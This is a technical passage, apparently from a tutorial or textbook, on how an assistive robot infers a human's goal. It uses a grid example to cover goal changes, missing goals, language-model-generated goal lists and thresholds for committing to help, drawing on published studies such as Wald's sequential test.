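The remedies so far soften the evidence without asking why someone would walk north and then south. A *goal-change step* builds in the obvious explanation, that the human has switched goals. Before each update, the helper recalculates the probability of every goal:

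new belief = (1 − s) × old belief + s/n

Here n is the number of goals and s is a small number that the designer chooses. The formula assumes that before each move, the human has probability s of picking a goal at random from the whole set. The pick may be the same goal as before, so the probability of a real change is s(n − 1)/n. With s at 0.05 and three goals, that is one in 30 per move. The step can prevent a goal's probability from reaching zero, and it raises a probability already at zero to s/n.

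If the goal-change step is used from the start, the dock's probability is 0.007 after three moves north. Before the helper processes the first move south, the goal-change step raises the dock's probability to 0.95 × 0.007 + 0.0167, or 0.023, and lowers each crate's to 0.488. Multiplying by the likelihoods of a move south gives 0.0173 for the dock and 0.0244 for each crate. Dividing by the total gives the dock a probability of 0.26. A second move south raises it to 0.84.

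| Rule | Dock after three steps north | After one step south | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 0.003 | 0.05 | 0.42 | 0.91 |
| Noise and a minimum of 0.01 | 0.010 | 0.13 | 0.69 | 0.97 |
| Square root of each likelihood | 0.038 | 0.13 | 0.37 | 0.70 |
| One-fifth old belief | 0.017 | 0.17 | 0.64 | 0.90 |
| Goal-change step, s = 0.05 | 0.007 | 0.26 | 0.84 | 0.99 |

The advantage of the goal-change step grows with the length of the walk. After five steps north and two south, it gives the dock a probability of 0.83, compared with 0.02 when the model allows only for noise. The goal-change step keeps the dock's probability from falling much below 0.004, so the helper needs about the same amount of new evidence to favor the dock however long the person walked north first.

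Forecasters face a similar problem when they follow the best of several experts and the best one sometimes changes. *Tracking the Best Expert* (Herbster and Warmuth, 1998) adapts an older method, which keeps one weight per expert, so that a new leader can take over quickly. It compares the method's loss with that of an ideal forecaster who knows in advance which expert to follow in each period. If the loss on each prediction is at most 1, the extra loss depends on the number of changes, the number of experts and the ideal forecaster's loss, but not on the length of the sequence. Log-loss has no upper limit, so this guarantee doesn't apply directly to a helper that measures its mistakes that way. It still suggests that a helper can allow for changes of goal without its extra loss growing with the length of the job.

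### What the goal-change step costs

The goal-change step makes old evidence fade even when the human hasn't changed goals. After three steps north and two west, L has a probability of 0.98 with the goal-change step and 0.99 with noise alone. The human still has to go three cells north and one west to reach crate L. If the human goes north first, those three steps fit both crates equally, and L's probability falls from 0.98 to 0.94 even though the human is walking towards it. With noise alone, it would stay at 0.99.

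Pauses have a larger effect. If the human stops at (−2,3) to answer a phone and the helper keeps applying the step without new evidence, L falls to 0.72 after ten time steps. A designer can reduce this effect by applying the step only when the human moves, but the human may well be receiving new instructions during the call.

The step also limits each goal's probability just before an update to at most 1 − s + s/n, which is 0.967 for three goals with s = 0.05. A move that favours no goal leaves the probabilities unchanged, so a goal can reach a threshold of 0.97 only immediately after an informative move.

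The value of s therefore needs to be chosen carefully. One change in 30 moves implies that about a quarter of nine-step walks include a change of goal, which seems high for a warehouse worker with a list of jobs. A larger s also makes it easier to mistake an ordinary error for a change of goal. If s were 0.25, one step south at (0,3) would put the probability of the dock at 0.62, even though the human might only have been stepping out of someone's way.

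Du, Bowman and Zhang (2026) measured some of these effects on a robot arm in *Capability-Aware Arbitration for Semantic Intent-Based Shared Control*. A model that interprets camera images estimated which of five instructions a person steering the arm wanted to carry out. The researchers combined each estimate with the earlier ones, assuming a 0.90 probability that the person kept the same instruction between estimates and a 0.025 probability of a switch to each of the other four. This is equivalent to s = 0.125.

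The unfiltered estimates switched to a wrong instruction 3.84 per cent of the time, and the filter cut this to 1.05 per cent. Accuracy barely changed, at about 79 per cent. However, the calibration error (the average gap between stated confidence and the actual rate of correct answers) rose from 7.6 to 17.3 per cent because the filtered probabilities were too high, even with a fairly large s. They were probably too high because successive images show nearly the same scene and the filter counts each as new evidence, just as the helper on the grid counted one detour round a forklift twice.

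Du and colleagues add that the filter can be slow to respond when the person really changes instructions. They compared it with a system that had no memory, so the delay comes from remembering old evidence. A larger s would shorten the delay but cause more false switches.

### How people interpret a change of direction

People seem to make a similar allowance when they watch others. In their 2009 experiments, Baker and colleagues showed participants a dot moving through a simple maze with three marked goals, and told them the dot was an intelligent alien. They then compared participants' judgements with four models. One assumed a fixed goal, another let the goal change after any move, and a third allowed for a *subgoal*, a place the dot wanted to visit on the way to its final goal. The fourth and simplest model used only the latest move.

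Sixteen people judged the dot's goal each time the animation paused. Another 16 saw a longer path and judged which goal the dot had been pursuing at an earlier point. In the last experiment, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys and predicted which route the dot would take from a new starting place. The table gives each model's correlation with the participants' answers.

| Model | Goal at the pause | Goal at an earlier point | Route from a new start |
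|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| Changing goal | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
| Subgoal | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Latest move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The latest-move model does surprisingly well in the first column, mainly because most paths pointed clearly to one goal. The models differed most on a few paths in a maze with a gap in one wall. On one of these paths, the dot moved round the wall, whereas a route to B would have gone through the gap. Its next moves suited A and B equally, but participants still rated A nearly twice as likely as B. They were therefore using the earlier detour as well as the latest move. When the dot then turned towards B, participants switched to B at once. The changing-goal model also switched, while the fixed-goal model still gave A the higher probability.

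The changing-goal model fitted these judgements best with a change probability of 0.25 per move, which plays the same role as s. For judgements about earlier points, the best value was 0.65. Part of the increase may come from the instructions, which told this group that scientists weren't sure how the aliens decided where to go. Neither number is a good default for a helper, because both describe what observers inferred from paths the experimenters designed, not how often people change their minds at work.

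The route predictions show that a goal-change step is the wrong way to explain a repeated detour. When the dot repeatedly went out of its way to pass through the same place, participants concluded that it wanted to go there and expected it to do so again. The changing-goal model treated each detour as a random change of goal, so it predicted more random changes later. If the human on the grid regularly walks north to (0,3) before going to the dock, the job probably requires something at (0,3). A helper should then add "fetch it, then go to the dock" to its goal set instead of raising s.

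### Deciding which past actions still count

A goal-change step discounts all old evidence at the same rate, but some past actions remain useful after a switch. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025), in *I've Changed My Mind*, give the example of a mason whose crew moves indoors when it starts to rain. The water and buckets a robot has fetched are still useful for cleaning tools, while any more mortar would go to waste. Similarly, someone who has chopped vegetables for a salad may use them in a stew.

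Their robot keeps several *candidate sequences*, each a subset of the person's past actions that could belong to the same recipe. It adds every new action to all of them. If at least one sequence still fits a recipe, the robot assumes the goal hasn't changed. If none does, it infers that the goal has changed and searches the person's past actions for subsets that fit a recipe together with the new action. It drops the most specialised actions first, because an action that appears in many recipes is more likely to remain useful.

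On the grid, a robot using a strict rule of this kind would infer a switch at the first step south, because no efficient route to any goal contains both north and south moves. It would then ignore the steps north and conclude that the goal is the dock. This is faster than any rule in the table, but the robot would also infer a switch if the human had merely taken one wrong step. In a kitchen, the rule can also be slow, because the robot has no reason to infer a switch while the steps of the new recipe still fit the old one.

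Ghose and colleagues tested the method in simulation with 30 recipes, which give 870 possible changes from one goal to another. One simulated human kept the same goal throughout. A second changed goals once, at a random point, and made no mistakes. A third also changed once but had a 10 per cent chance of a mistake at each step. The main comparison was with a recursive Bayesian filter adapted from Jain and Argall, which already includes a goal-change step.

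When the goal stayed fixed, both methods made their last wrong guess about halfway through the task. When it changed, the new method identified the second recipe sooner, guessed correctly more often and wasted fewer steps, even with the human who made mistakes. It isn't clear how much of this improvement comes from choosing which past actions to keep. With the new method, the robot also chose its own actions so that the person's next move would reveal more about the recipe, while the Bayesian filter only inferred the recipe from the person's actions. A fairer test would give both methods the same way of choosing the robot's actions.

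The demonstration on a real robot is much weaker evidence, because the human partner was one of the researchers. The partner started a berry smoothie, then switched to a fruit parfait by adding yogurt to a glass instead of the blender. The new method detected the change quickly, while the Bayesian filter had difficulty detecting it until the final step. The partner made the same revealing move at the same moment with both methods, which keeps the comparison fair but doesn't test less obvious changes of mind.

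The set-up also simplified the task. The person and robot took turns, neither could wait or repeat an action, and the robot needed two to five seconds to choose each move. The robot started with a complete list of the recipes the person might switch to.

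## When the human's real goal is not on the list

Suppose the human in the running case wants neither crate nor the dock, but a toolbox at (−6,3) that the designer left out of the goal set. The toolbox is 9 steps away, and the human walks three steps north and then six west. The first five moves are the same as before, so the helper again gives crate L a probability of 0.99 after them. One step later the human is at (−3,3), directly south of L, and the probability is 0.999. The human then continues west to the toolbox, which is twice as far from L as (−3,3) is, but the helper still gives L a probability of 0.999.

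The first step past the crate has a likelihood of only 0.083 under L, but that is higher than the 0.05 under R and the dock, so L's probability rises slightly. The last two steps have a likelihood of 0.05 under all three goals and change nothing. Bayes' rule divides by the sum over the listed goals, so the updated probabilities don't show how small that sum was. Because these probabilities must add up to one, evidence for an unlisted goal can raise the probability of whichever listed goal fits it least badly.

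The same problem arises in statistics when all the models being fitted are wrong. According to *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* (2010), the probability then concentrates on the models that come closest to predicting the data. If several come equally close, the probability can alternate between them forever. If a human wanted something at (0,6), midway between the crates, and wobbled a little on the way north, the helper's belief would swing from L to R and back.

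Keeping every listed goal's probability above zero doesn't help, because the toolbox isn't on the list. A minimum of 0.01 per goal holds L at 0.98. The goal-change step lowers L to 0.91 by the time the human arrives, but it moves the difference to R and the dock, which the human doesn't want either. Even Masters and Sardina's self-adjusting rule, which lowers β when the human's steps are wasteful for every listed goal, leaves L at 0.89.

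### Adding "none of these"

One remedy is to add a "none of these" hypothesis, under which the human's goal is not on the list. The simplest version assumes that a human with an unlisted goal is equally likely to step in any of the four directions, so every move has a likelihood of 0.25. A move that suits L has a likelihood of 0.45 under L, so it lowers the odds of "none of these" relative to L. A move with a likelihood of 0.05 under L multiplies those odds by five.

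The table shows the belief in L as the human walks west. "None of these" starts at 0.1 in the last two rows, and the other goals share the rest equally.

| Rule | L at (−2,3) | L at (−3,3) | L at (−4,3) | L at (−5,3) | L at (−6,3) | "None of these" at (−6,3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noise alone | 0.99 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | 0.999 | not listed |
| Goal-change step, s = 0.05 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.98 | 0.94 | 0.91 | not listed |
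| "None of these" | 0.97 | 0.99 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.58 | 0.42 |
| "None of these" and goal-change step | 0.95 | 0.97 | 0.87 | 0.57 | 0.21 | 0.77 |

The combination works best because the goal-change step keeps the probability of "none of these" from falling too far during the first six moves. Every rule still gives L a probability of at least 0.97 at (−3,3). This is not a flaw in the rules, because the first six moves lie on a shortest route to L and could not have revealed the toolbox. A helper that had already committed to L would have to turn back.

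The likelihood of 0.25 is the weak point, because people with unlisted goals walk purposefully to places the designer forgot rather than wandering at random. *Philosophy and the practice of Bayesian statistics* warns against treating "none of the above" as a small technical fix, because even a statistician who could calculate its likelihood would find that it changed the other probabilities substantially. The prior also matters a great deal. If "none of these" started at 0.01 instead of 0.1, and the helper used no goal-change step, its probability would reach only 0.06 by the time the human got to the toolbox.

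### Testing whether any goal fits

A helper can also check how well each goal explains the human's moves before it compares the goals. In *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections*, Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues (2020) point out that a robot can carefully track its uncertainty about which hypothesis is correct without considering that they may all be wrong. In their test, if the goal set is adequate, a fairly high β should explain the human's behaviour under at least one goal. If every goal requires a low β, the human is either very erratic or pursuing a goal that is not on the list.

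The idea came from work on robots that avoid people rather than help them. *Probabilistically Safe Robot Planning with Confidence-Based Human Predictions* (Fisac, Bajcsy and colleagues, 2018) describes a small drone that has to fly safely around a walking person. The person might head for a place missing from the drone's model or step around a coffee spill the drone couldn't detect. The drone kept probabilities for about ten values of β and updated them as the person moved. When the low values gained probability, its predictions of the person's path spread out and it planned more cautiously.

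Zurek, Bobu and colleagues (2021), in *Situational Confidence Assistance for Lifelong Shared Autonomy*, applied the test to a robot arm that helps a person steer it. For each goal, they estimated

β = (time steps so far × number of control dimensions) ÷ (2 × wasted cost)

The wasted cost is the cost of the path so far plus the lowest cost of finishing, minus the cost of the best complete path. Adding a constant to it keeps β finite when the path is perfect. If the estimates for all the goals are below a limit, the robot concludes that the person's goal is missing from its list.

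That formula suits the continuous motion of an arm, but the helper on the grid can do the equivalent by finding the β that makes the observed moves most probable under each goal. For L, raising β keeps improving the fit while the human is still on a shortest route. The best value is 1.00 after the first step past the crate, 0.63 after the second and 0.41 at the toolbox. For R and the dock, it is zero by then. A helper with a minimum β of 0.5 would therefore detect that the real goal was not on its list when the human reached the toolbox, even though its ordinary belief still gave L a probability of 0.999.

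A simpler check is to calculate how likely the human's moves would be if the leading goal were right. With β at ln 3, a human going to L would waste a step at (−3,3) with probability 0.25, and at each of the next two cells with probability 0.1, so the chance of wasting all three steps is 1 in 400. Like the β test, this check can reject L without identifying another goal.

Zurek and colleagues demonstrated the fault on a simulated arm moving efficiently towards an unlisted target. The belief in one listed goal rose quickly to about 1, and a robot that based its assistance on that belief would then have taken all control from the user. The fitted β stayed low for both listed goals, so a robot that based its assistance on β would have left the user in full control.

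Eleven people then steered the arm from a keyboard. When the task was not on the robot's list, they pressed fewer keys and stayed closer to the intended path if the robot used the β test than if it blended in help for its best guess. They did about as well as with no help, as expected, because the test works by withdrawing help. With a listed goal, the test did no worse than ordinary blending. After five demonstrations of an unlisted task, the robot could add it to the list, and its help then reduced the effort of pouring from a cup. Most participants had a technical background, and a real arm with a joystick would be harder to control.

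The test can fail in two ways. Zurek and colleagues note that a very erratic person pursuing a listed goal may appear to have an unlisted one. Bobu and colleagues describe the opposite error, in which the robot mistakes an unlisted goal for a listed one pursued slightly carelessly. They expect this error to become more common as the set of hypotheses grows, because a richer set offers more ways to explain almost any behavior.

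### Letting a language model write the list

After a helper detects that the person's goal is not on its list, it still needs a better list. In *Assisting for Open-Ended Tasks*, by Fu, Xu and colleagues, a language model writes the list and keeps revising it while a person steers a robot arm with a joystick. They describe the system as a *particle filter*, a method that keeps a weighted set of guesses (here, goals such as "open the oven") and replaces some of them as evidence arrives.

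The language model receives a description of the scene and a history of completed and rejected goals. Several copies of the request run in parallel, and each proposes goals as an action and an object. The system groups proposals that mean the same thing and goes through them one at a time until its estimated coverage reaches 0.95. The estimate comes from the Good-Turing formula:

coverage = 1 − (number of goals proposed exactly once ÷ total number of proposals)

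The next proposal is quite likely to name a new goal if many goals have come up only once, but probably not if nearly all have come up repeatedly. Suppose the first 40 proposals for the grid name crate L 18 times, crate R 12 times, the dock 8 times and two other places once each. Coverage is then 1 − 2/40, or 0.95, and the system stops collecting proposals. It drops the two places proposed once and gives L a starting probability of 18/38, or 0.47, R 0.32 and the dock 0.21.

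This measures coverage of what the model would propose, which may differ from what the human wants. If the model never proposes the toolbox, coverage can reach 1 even though the real goal is missing. If the toolbox is one of the two places proposed once, the rule discards it. Applied literally, the rule would also stop after two identical proposals, because no goal would have come up exactly once. A designer should probably require a minimum number of proposals.

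The joystick then updates the weights. For every goal on the list, the robot works out how it would move to help, and compares that direction with the person's input, averaged over one second. The likelihood is proportional to

exp(β × (cosine similarity + 1))

Cosine similarity is 1 when the two directions match, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. The helpful motion does not have to point straight at an object. For example, opening an oven means lining up with the door and then pulling. The robot then applies its cap of 0.95.

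If the similarity is below zero for every goal, the robot selects none of them and the person keeps full control. The system also reports the failure to the language model, which uses it when proposing the next batch. This is an absolute test of fit, but a lenient one, because it rejects every goal only if the person's input points more than 90 degrees away from the helpful motion for each one. If those motions pointed straight at the goals on the grid, the test would reject all three as soon as the human stepped west from (−4,3). At (0,0) it could never reject all three, because every direction lies within 90 degrees of a crate or the dock. Adding goals makes the test even more lenient.

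Even after a goal's weight passes 0.8 and the robot starts helping, the arm's motion is only one-tenth the robot's command and nine-tenths the person's, and only the person opens and closes the gripper. If the robot's command is as strong as the person's but at right angles to it, the arm moves about 6 degrees off the person's direction. The robot's small share of control may protect the user from a wrong goal as much as the inference does.

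### The trial with 12 people

Fu and colleagues tested the system on tabletop tasks with 12 people from a university campus, six of whom had experience with robots. They compared it with unaided joystick control and two other systems, SAPS and CASPER. SAPS steers a pretrained robot policy and had an advantage because users told it their goal aloud. Like the new system, CASPER uses a model to list possible goals, but it picks one and takes over the task once the user confirms it. CASPER and the new system began with a library of suitable skills in two of the three scenes and with none in the third.

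Task times and success rates with the new system were similar to those with unaided control, but people spent less time steering. On the tasks with prepared skills, the new system succeeded more often and took less total time than SAPS or CASPER, and it inferred the goal more accurately than CASPER. In the third scene, people had to steer through each whole task the first time. The system wrote skills from those examples, and by the third attempt everyone succeeded, whereas about 67 per cent of attempts with SAPS succeeded. People made three attempts only with the new system, so practice may account for some of that difference.

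Eleven of the 12 participants preferred the new system, and the other preferred unaided control. Users complained that CASPER "kept interrupting by predicting the wrong goal" and that SAPS often resisted their inputs. Most preferred the new system even though it saved almost no time, which suggests that they valued having less steering to do without the robot interfering. Printed markers identified the objects, which made perception easier than it would be in a home.

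CASPER did much better in its designers' own trial, in which 13 people steered a mobile robot through tasks of several steps (Liu, Shah and colleagues, *CASPER*, 2025). With CASPER, they succeeded 88.9 per cent of the time, compared with 76.4 per cent without help, and their average completion time fell from 256 to 218.5 seconds. When the gripper carried pasta past a box of sweetener, methods that relied on the gripper's motion could predict that the user wanted to pour the pasta into the box. CASPER used common sense about objects and chose the pan. Liu and colleagues used GPT-4o and Fu and colleagues ran CASPER with GPT-OSS-120B, so the change of model may explain some of the wrong guesses. Each team also chose tasks for testing its own system.

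### Building the list from conversation

New goals can also come from sources other than movement. *Open-Universe Assistance Games* (Ma, Qu and colleagues, 2025) treats the person's goals as a changing set of unknown size, and the helper scores by satisfying the goals currently active. For example, someone shopping for a cake may start with "buy cake ingredients", narrow it to a vanilla cake for 12, and then add that it must contain no dairy.

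The GOOD method uses a language model to propose sets of goals from the conversation and remove those that no longer fit. In one version, the model also compares goal sets in pairs and picks the more likely one. A win adds 2 to a set's winning score, and a loss adds 2 to its losing score. GOOD estimates a probability distribution for each set's win rate and acts on a set when that distribution has a mean of at least 0.85 and a variance below 0.02. Three straight wins are enough, since they give a mean of 7/8 and a variance of 0.012.

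These scores don't have to sum to one, so several goal sets can pass together. The model can also score both sets in a pair as unlikely, and then each gets a loss of 1. If every guess on the list is bad, they can therefore all score badly, which is impossible for a belief that must sum to one.

Ma and colleagues tested GOOD with people simulated by a language model. Human raters gave its shopping baskets 75 per cent, compared with 65 per cent for an agent that worked from the whole conversation without tracking goals. On household robot tasks, GOOD scored 63 per cent and the other agent 44 per cent. But with the same language model, the household tasks took about 14 minutes with GOOD and 4 without it.

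GOOD did less well in the cooking simulations that Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2025) report in *Open-Ended Goal Inference through Actions and Language for Human-Robot Collaboration*. When it had to propose the recipes itself, it caused an average of 13.4 unnecessary steps per recipe. Ghose and colleagues' own method, which also used the person's actions, caused 4.9 without asking any questions. GOOD learns only from dialogue, so it couldn't use most of what the simulated cook did.

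### What a longer list costs

Adding the toolbox to the goal set solves the original problem. With four goals at equal priors, the helper gives the toolbox 0.82 at (−3,3) and 0.98 at (−4,3). But the addition also delays help for a human who wants L and walks three steps north, two west and then north again. With three goals on the list, L reached 0.90 after the fourth move. With the toolbox added, L is at 0.36 after the fourth move and 0.26 after the fifth, because west is the only good move from (0,3) for someone going to the toolbox. L reaches 0.94 after two more steps north, so the helper waits seven moves to give help that saves six moves.

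In *AvE*, Du, Tiomkin and colleagues (2020) found that a very long list of goals could be as harmful as a list missing the real one. In their grid simulation, blocks surrounded a human in the centre, and a helper that inferred the human's goal could move the blocks. The human always reached the goal when the helper considered two goals and one was correct, but succeeded 55 per cent of the time when neither was correct and 50 per cent when the helper considered every cell. In the failures, the helper put a block on the real goal and the human stopped beside it, so the helper had no further moves to learn from. A helper that ignored goals and tried to keep as many places as possible within the human's reach succeeded every time, but the human took 4.8 steps on average instead of 2.6.

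A robot that lacks a full list of goals can cause more unnecessary steps without settling on a goal any later. Ghose and colleagues' robot caused 4.90 unnecessary steps per recipe when it proposed recipes itself and 1.92 when it had the full list of 30, but its last wrong guess came about 60 per cent of the way through the task in both cases.

A helper can track only a few goals at a time, instead of a long list, and propose new ones as it watches. Zhi-Xuan, Kang and colleagues (2024), in *Infinite Ends from Finite Samples*, modelled this with a game in which a player stacks lettered blocks to spell a word. Depending on the blocks, 145 to 807 words were possible. After each move, the model proposed words that would complete the letters already stacked, then used inverse planning to discard those for which the player's moves made little sense. If "ink" is already stacked, "pink" is a natural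 guess, but it becomes unlikely if the player puts a T on top of the P needed to spell it.

The model was about as accurate as one that considered every possible word, with much less computation. But even when it kept ten guesses, it gave the true word an average probability of only 0.18. The version that kept two guesses best matched the answers of 100 people who played the game. When the first few blocks suggested the wrong word, both the people and the model tended to keep it after later moves had made it unlikely.

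## Setting the threshold for committing to one goal

After one step west in the running case, crate L has a probability of 0.90. The helper needs a rule to decide whether that is enough to commit.

Three rules are common. A helper can commit when one goal reaches a fixed probability, when the leading goal leads the runner-up by a set margin, or after a fixed number of moves. The table applies these rules to three walks from (0,0), using the noisy-rational model with β = ln 3. The figure in brackets is the leading goal's probability when the helper commits.

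| Rule | North three times, then west twice | South all the way | West once, then north |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of 0.57 | Move 4 (0.90) | Move 1 (0.88) | Move 1 (0.77) |
| Probability of 0.80 | Move 4 (0.90) | Move 1 (0.88) | Move 2 (0.88) |
| Probability of 0.95 | Move 5 (0.99) | Move 2 (0.99) | Not while the human walks north |
| Lead of 0.30 | Move 4 (0.90) | Move 1 (0.88) | Move 1 (0.77) |
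| Three moves | Move 3 (0.50, a tie) | Move 3 (above 0.99) | Move 3 (0.90) |

Committing after a fixed number of moves is the easiest rule to program, but it doesn't depend on what the moves were. Under this rule, the AI commits on the first walk while the crates are equally likely, and on the second it keeps watching even though the human is obviously going to the dock.

Requiring the most probable goal to lead the runner-up by a set margin prevents the helper from committing at a tie. But when there are many possible goals, the leader can be well ahead and still probably wrong. If one recipe out of 30 has a probability of 0.35 and no other has more than 0.05, the lead is at least 0.30, but the helper would be wrong about two times in three. A fixed probability threshold doesn't have this problem, and a designer can work out a sensible value by weighing the consequences of right and wrong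 help.

### The break-even probability

Suppose correct help saves a certain number of steps (the gain) and wrong help adds a certain number (the loss). If the leading goal has probability p, the expected payoff of committing to it is

p × gain − (1 − p) × loss

This is positive when p is greater than

loss ÷ (gain + loss)

which is the *break-even probability*. In the running case the gain is 6 and the loss is 8, so it is 8/14, or 0.57. Below that, the helper does better to stay out of the way.

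The formula also gives the ratio of harm to benefit that a chosen threshold implies. A designer who chooses 0.90 because it sounds safe is implicitly assuming that wrong help does nine times as much harm as correct help does good. Fu and colleagues used a threshold of 0.80, which implies a ratio of four to one. That threshold looks cautious for a robot that supplies only a tenth of the arm's motion.

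Different actions can have different break-even points. If switching on a light near crate L would save 6 steps when L is the goal and waste only 2 when it isn't, the action's break-even probability is 2/8, or 0.25. The helper could reasonably switch on the light while L and R are still tied.

The figure of 0.57 applies only to a helper that acts at once. Each move spent waiting reduces the payoff of acting by one step, while never acting still scores zero, so after t steps of waiting the break-even probability is (8 + t)/14. It is 0.86 after the fourth move, 0.93 after the fifth and 1 after the sixth, when even correct help would no longer save anything. L's probability of 0.90 after the fourth move is just high enough, and acting then would save 0.6 steps on average. A helper with a fixed threshold of 0.57 would also have committed then at a probability of 0.60, making the job 3.6 steps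 longer on average.

### When another move is worth waiting for

Passing the break-even point shows only that committing now is better than never helping. Waiting for another move may be better still.

Suppose the human's first move is west. L then has a probability of 0.77, well above the break-even value of 0.64 for a helper that has waited one step. Committing now has an expected payoff of 1.8 steps. If the helper waits for one more move, there are three main possibilities:

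| Second move | Chance of it | Leading goal's probability | Best choice | Expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| West | 0.36 | 0.97 | Commit to L | 3.6 |
| North | 0.39 | 0.88 | Commit to L | 2.4 |
| South or east | 0.25 | 0.60 or less | Don't help | 0 |

The average is 2.2, so waiting is better. The helper loses a step when the extra move confirms L, but it avoids some of the mistakes it would have made by committing at 0.77.

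Whether the helper should wait depends on the penalty for delay and on what the next move could reveal. If each step of delay subtracted 2 instead of 1, committing after the first move would be worth 0.8 and waiting 0.7, so the helper should commit. If the human had just entered a corridor that led only north, the helper would learn nothing about the goal from the next step, and waiting for it would reduce the expected payoff from 1.8 to 0.8, even with a penalty of 1. The best threshold is therefore highest when the penalty for delay is small and the next move is likely to be informative.

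After the fourth move of the running case, committing at a probability of 0.90 gives the helper an expected score of 0.6, while waiting for the fifth move gives about 0.3. Waiting scores lower because only another step west would then justify committing, and the human is more likely to do something else. Raising the threshold to 0.95 to be safe would therefore lower the helper's expected score.

### Wald's sequential test

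Statisticians study the same choice between deciding and collecting more evidence. *Sequential Tests of Statistical Hypotheses* (Wald, 1945) set out the *sequential probability ratio test*, which decides between two hypotheses. After each observation, the test divides the probability of all the data so far under one hypothesis by their probability under the other. It stops when this ratio reaches an upper or a lower boundary.

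The calculation is easiest with logarithms, because each move then adds a number to a running total:

log-odds of L against R = ln(prior of L ÷ prior of R) + sum over moves of ln(likelihood under L ÷ likelihood under R)

With equal priors, the total starts at zero. While the human is between the two crates' columns and south of their row, a step west adds ln 9 (about 2.2), a step east subtracts the same amount, and a step north or south leaves it unchanged. For an error rate of about 5 per cent, the designer sets the boundaries at ratios of 19 to 1 (0.95 ÷ 0.05) in either direction, or 2.94 and −2.94 on the logarithmic scale. One step west gives a ratio of only 9, so the helper commits to L after two, when the ratio reaches 81.

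The boundary limits the error rate because every sequence of moves that ends in a commitment to L is at least 19 times as probable under L as under R. The total chance of committing to L, summed over all those sequences, must therefore also be at least 19 times as high under L as under R. It can't exceed 1 under L, so it can't exceed 1/19, or 5.3 per cent, under R. This limit holds however long the helper keeps watching, even if it checks the evidence after every move.

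With two goals and equal priors, a ratio of 19 means a probability of 0.95, so the test is equivalent to a fixed-probability rule. Unequal priors shift the starting probabilities. If the human goes to L three times as often as to R, a threshold of 0.95 requires one step west to commit to L but two steps east to commit to R, and the probability of the chosen goal is then 0.96 in both cases.

Wald and Wolfowitz proved that no other test with error rates as low as the sequential test's needs fewer observations on average, whichever hypothesis is true. The advantage over counting a fixed number of moves can be large. Suppose the crates were much further apart, so that the human could take many sideways steps, each pointing to the correct crate nine times in ten. A helper that stopped when one direction was two steps ahead would be wrong 1.2 per cent of the time and would need 2.4 sideways steps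 on average. A helper that always counted a fixed number and followed the majority would need five to do as well, because it would keep counting even after the first two agreed, when the sequential test would have stopped.

The proof applies to two precisely specified hypotheses, and the standard version assumes that observations are independent and that their probabilities stay the same. On a real floor, those probabilities change as the human nears a goal or a wall. The test minimises the number of observations for given error rates, so the designer still has to choose those rates by weighing the gain from committing to the right goal, the loss from committing to the wrong one and the harm from delay.

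With three or more goals, the helper can commit when any goal's probability reaches the threshold, or when the leading goal's odds against each rival reach a boundary. These rules are equivalent only when there are two goals. A goal that is at least 19 times as probable as each of its rivals has a probability of at least 0.90 if there are three goals, but may have only 0.40 if there are 30. This is because the second rule controls the risk of confusing the leading goal with one particular rival, and the small risks from 29 rivals can add up to a large total risk.

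### Overshoot

In the running case, the helper commits at the same move for every threshold from 0.50 to 0.89, because L's probability jumps from 0.498 after the third step north to 0.899 after the first step west. The amount by which the probability exceeds the threshold is called *overshoot*.

A threshold of 0.50 is less risky on this walk than it may look, because the helper commits at 0.90 and should be wrong only one time in ten. The sequential test also overshoots its boundaries of 19 to 1. Its two-step margin gives a ratio of 81 to 1, so it makes errors 1.2 per cent of the time instead of 5.

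Because of overshoot, a tiny increase in the threshold can also delay help by a whole move. Raising it from 0.89 to 0.90 does this, because a probability of 0.899 falls just short of the new threshold. A designer who wants to compare thresholds should first list the probabilities that common walks produce, then test one threshold in each gap between them. Testing 0.60, 0.70 and 0.80 on the walk in the running example would give identical results, which someone could mistake for evidence that the threshold doesn't matter. If the human steps west first, however, L reaches 0.77 and then 0.88 on successive moves, so a threshold of 0.80 commits one move later than a threshold of 0.70.

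The gaps are smaller when β is low. With the forklift example's β of about 0.20, L passes 0.50 on the first step west and 0.57 on the second, so the AI would commit one move later with a threshold of 0.57 than with one of 0.50.

### Finding the point of commitment on a map

If the starting point and all the goals are known, a designer can work out some of this before anyone moves. The main example in *Cost-Based Goal Recognition in Navigational Domains* (Masters and Sardina, 2019) is an airport where security staff want to know whether a person is heading for a particular gate. Staff could track the person until that gate became the most probable goal. But the cost-based ranking depends only on where the person started and where they are now, so staff could instead calculate it for every location in advance and make a map.

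The AI can also use a shortcut that requires no probabilities, the *radius of maximum probability*. This is the distance from a goal within which that goal is certain to rank first. For a goal g and one rival, the radius is the distance between the two goals, plus the distance from the start to g, minus the distance from the start to the rival, all divided by two. With several rivals, the radius is the smallest result. The formula locates the point between the goals where the person has come equally far towards each since the start. Inside the radius, they have made more progress towards g.

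In the running example, the crates are 6 steps apart and each is 9 steps from the start. L's radius is (6 + 9 − 9)/2 = 3 against R and 9 against the dock, so the smaller value, 3, applies. The dock's radius is 6. A single step south from (0,0) puts the human inside the dock's radius, which matches the jump in the dock's probability to 0.88.

The radius is much less useful for L. L's probability reaches 0.90 when the human is still 5 steps away, and a helper that waited until the human was within 3 steps would save nothing. Masters and Sardina stress that the radius guarantees a goal's lead inside the circle but doesn't determine which goal leads outside it. The radius can even be zero, as when a workbench stands directly on the way to a crate, because the human's approach to the bench never rules out the crate.

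A goal can also rank first without being probable enough to commit to. Suppose the human walks by a shortest route to (−1,6), two steps east of L and inside its radius. The cost-difference formula gives L a probability of 0.83 if β is ln 3, but only 0.44 if β is 0.1. L ranks first in both cases, but with the lower β, a helper with a threshold of 0.57 would still be waiting.

Masters and Sardina encountered this sensitivity in tests on 774 problems, which used maps from a video game and layouts of connected rooms. With β at 1, the formula tended to return probabilities of 1 or 0. With β at 0.01, it gave nearly equal probabilities to all the goals. They settled on 0.1. The choice of β did not affect the order of the goals, which they were testing, but it would change the behaviour of a helper with a fixed threshold.

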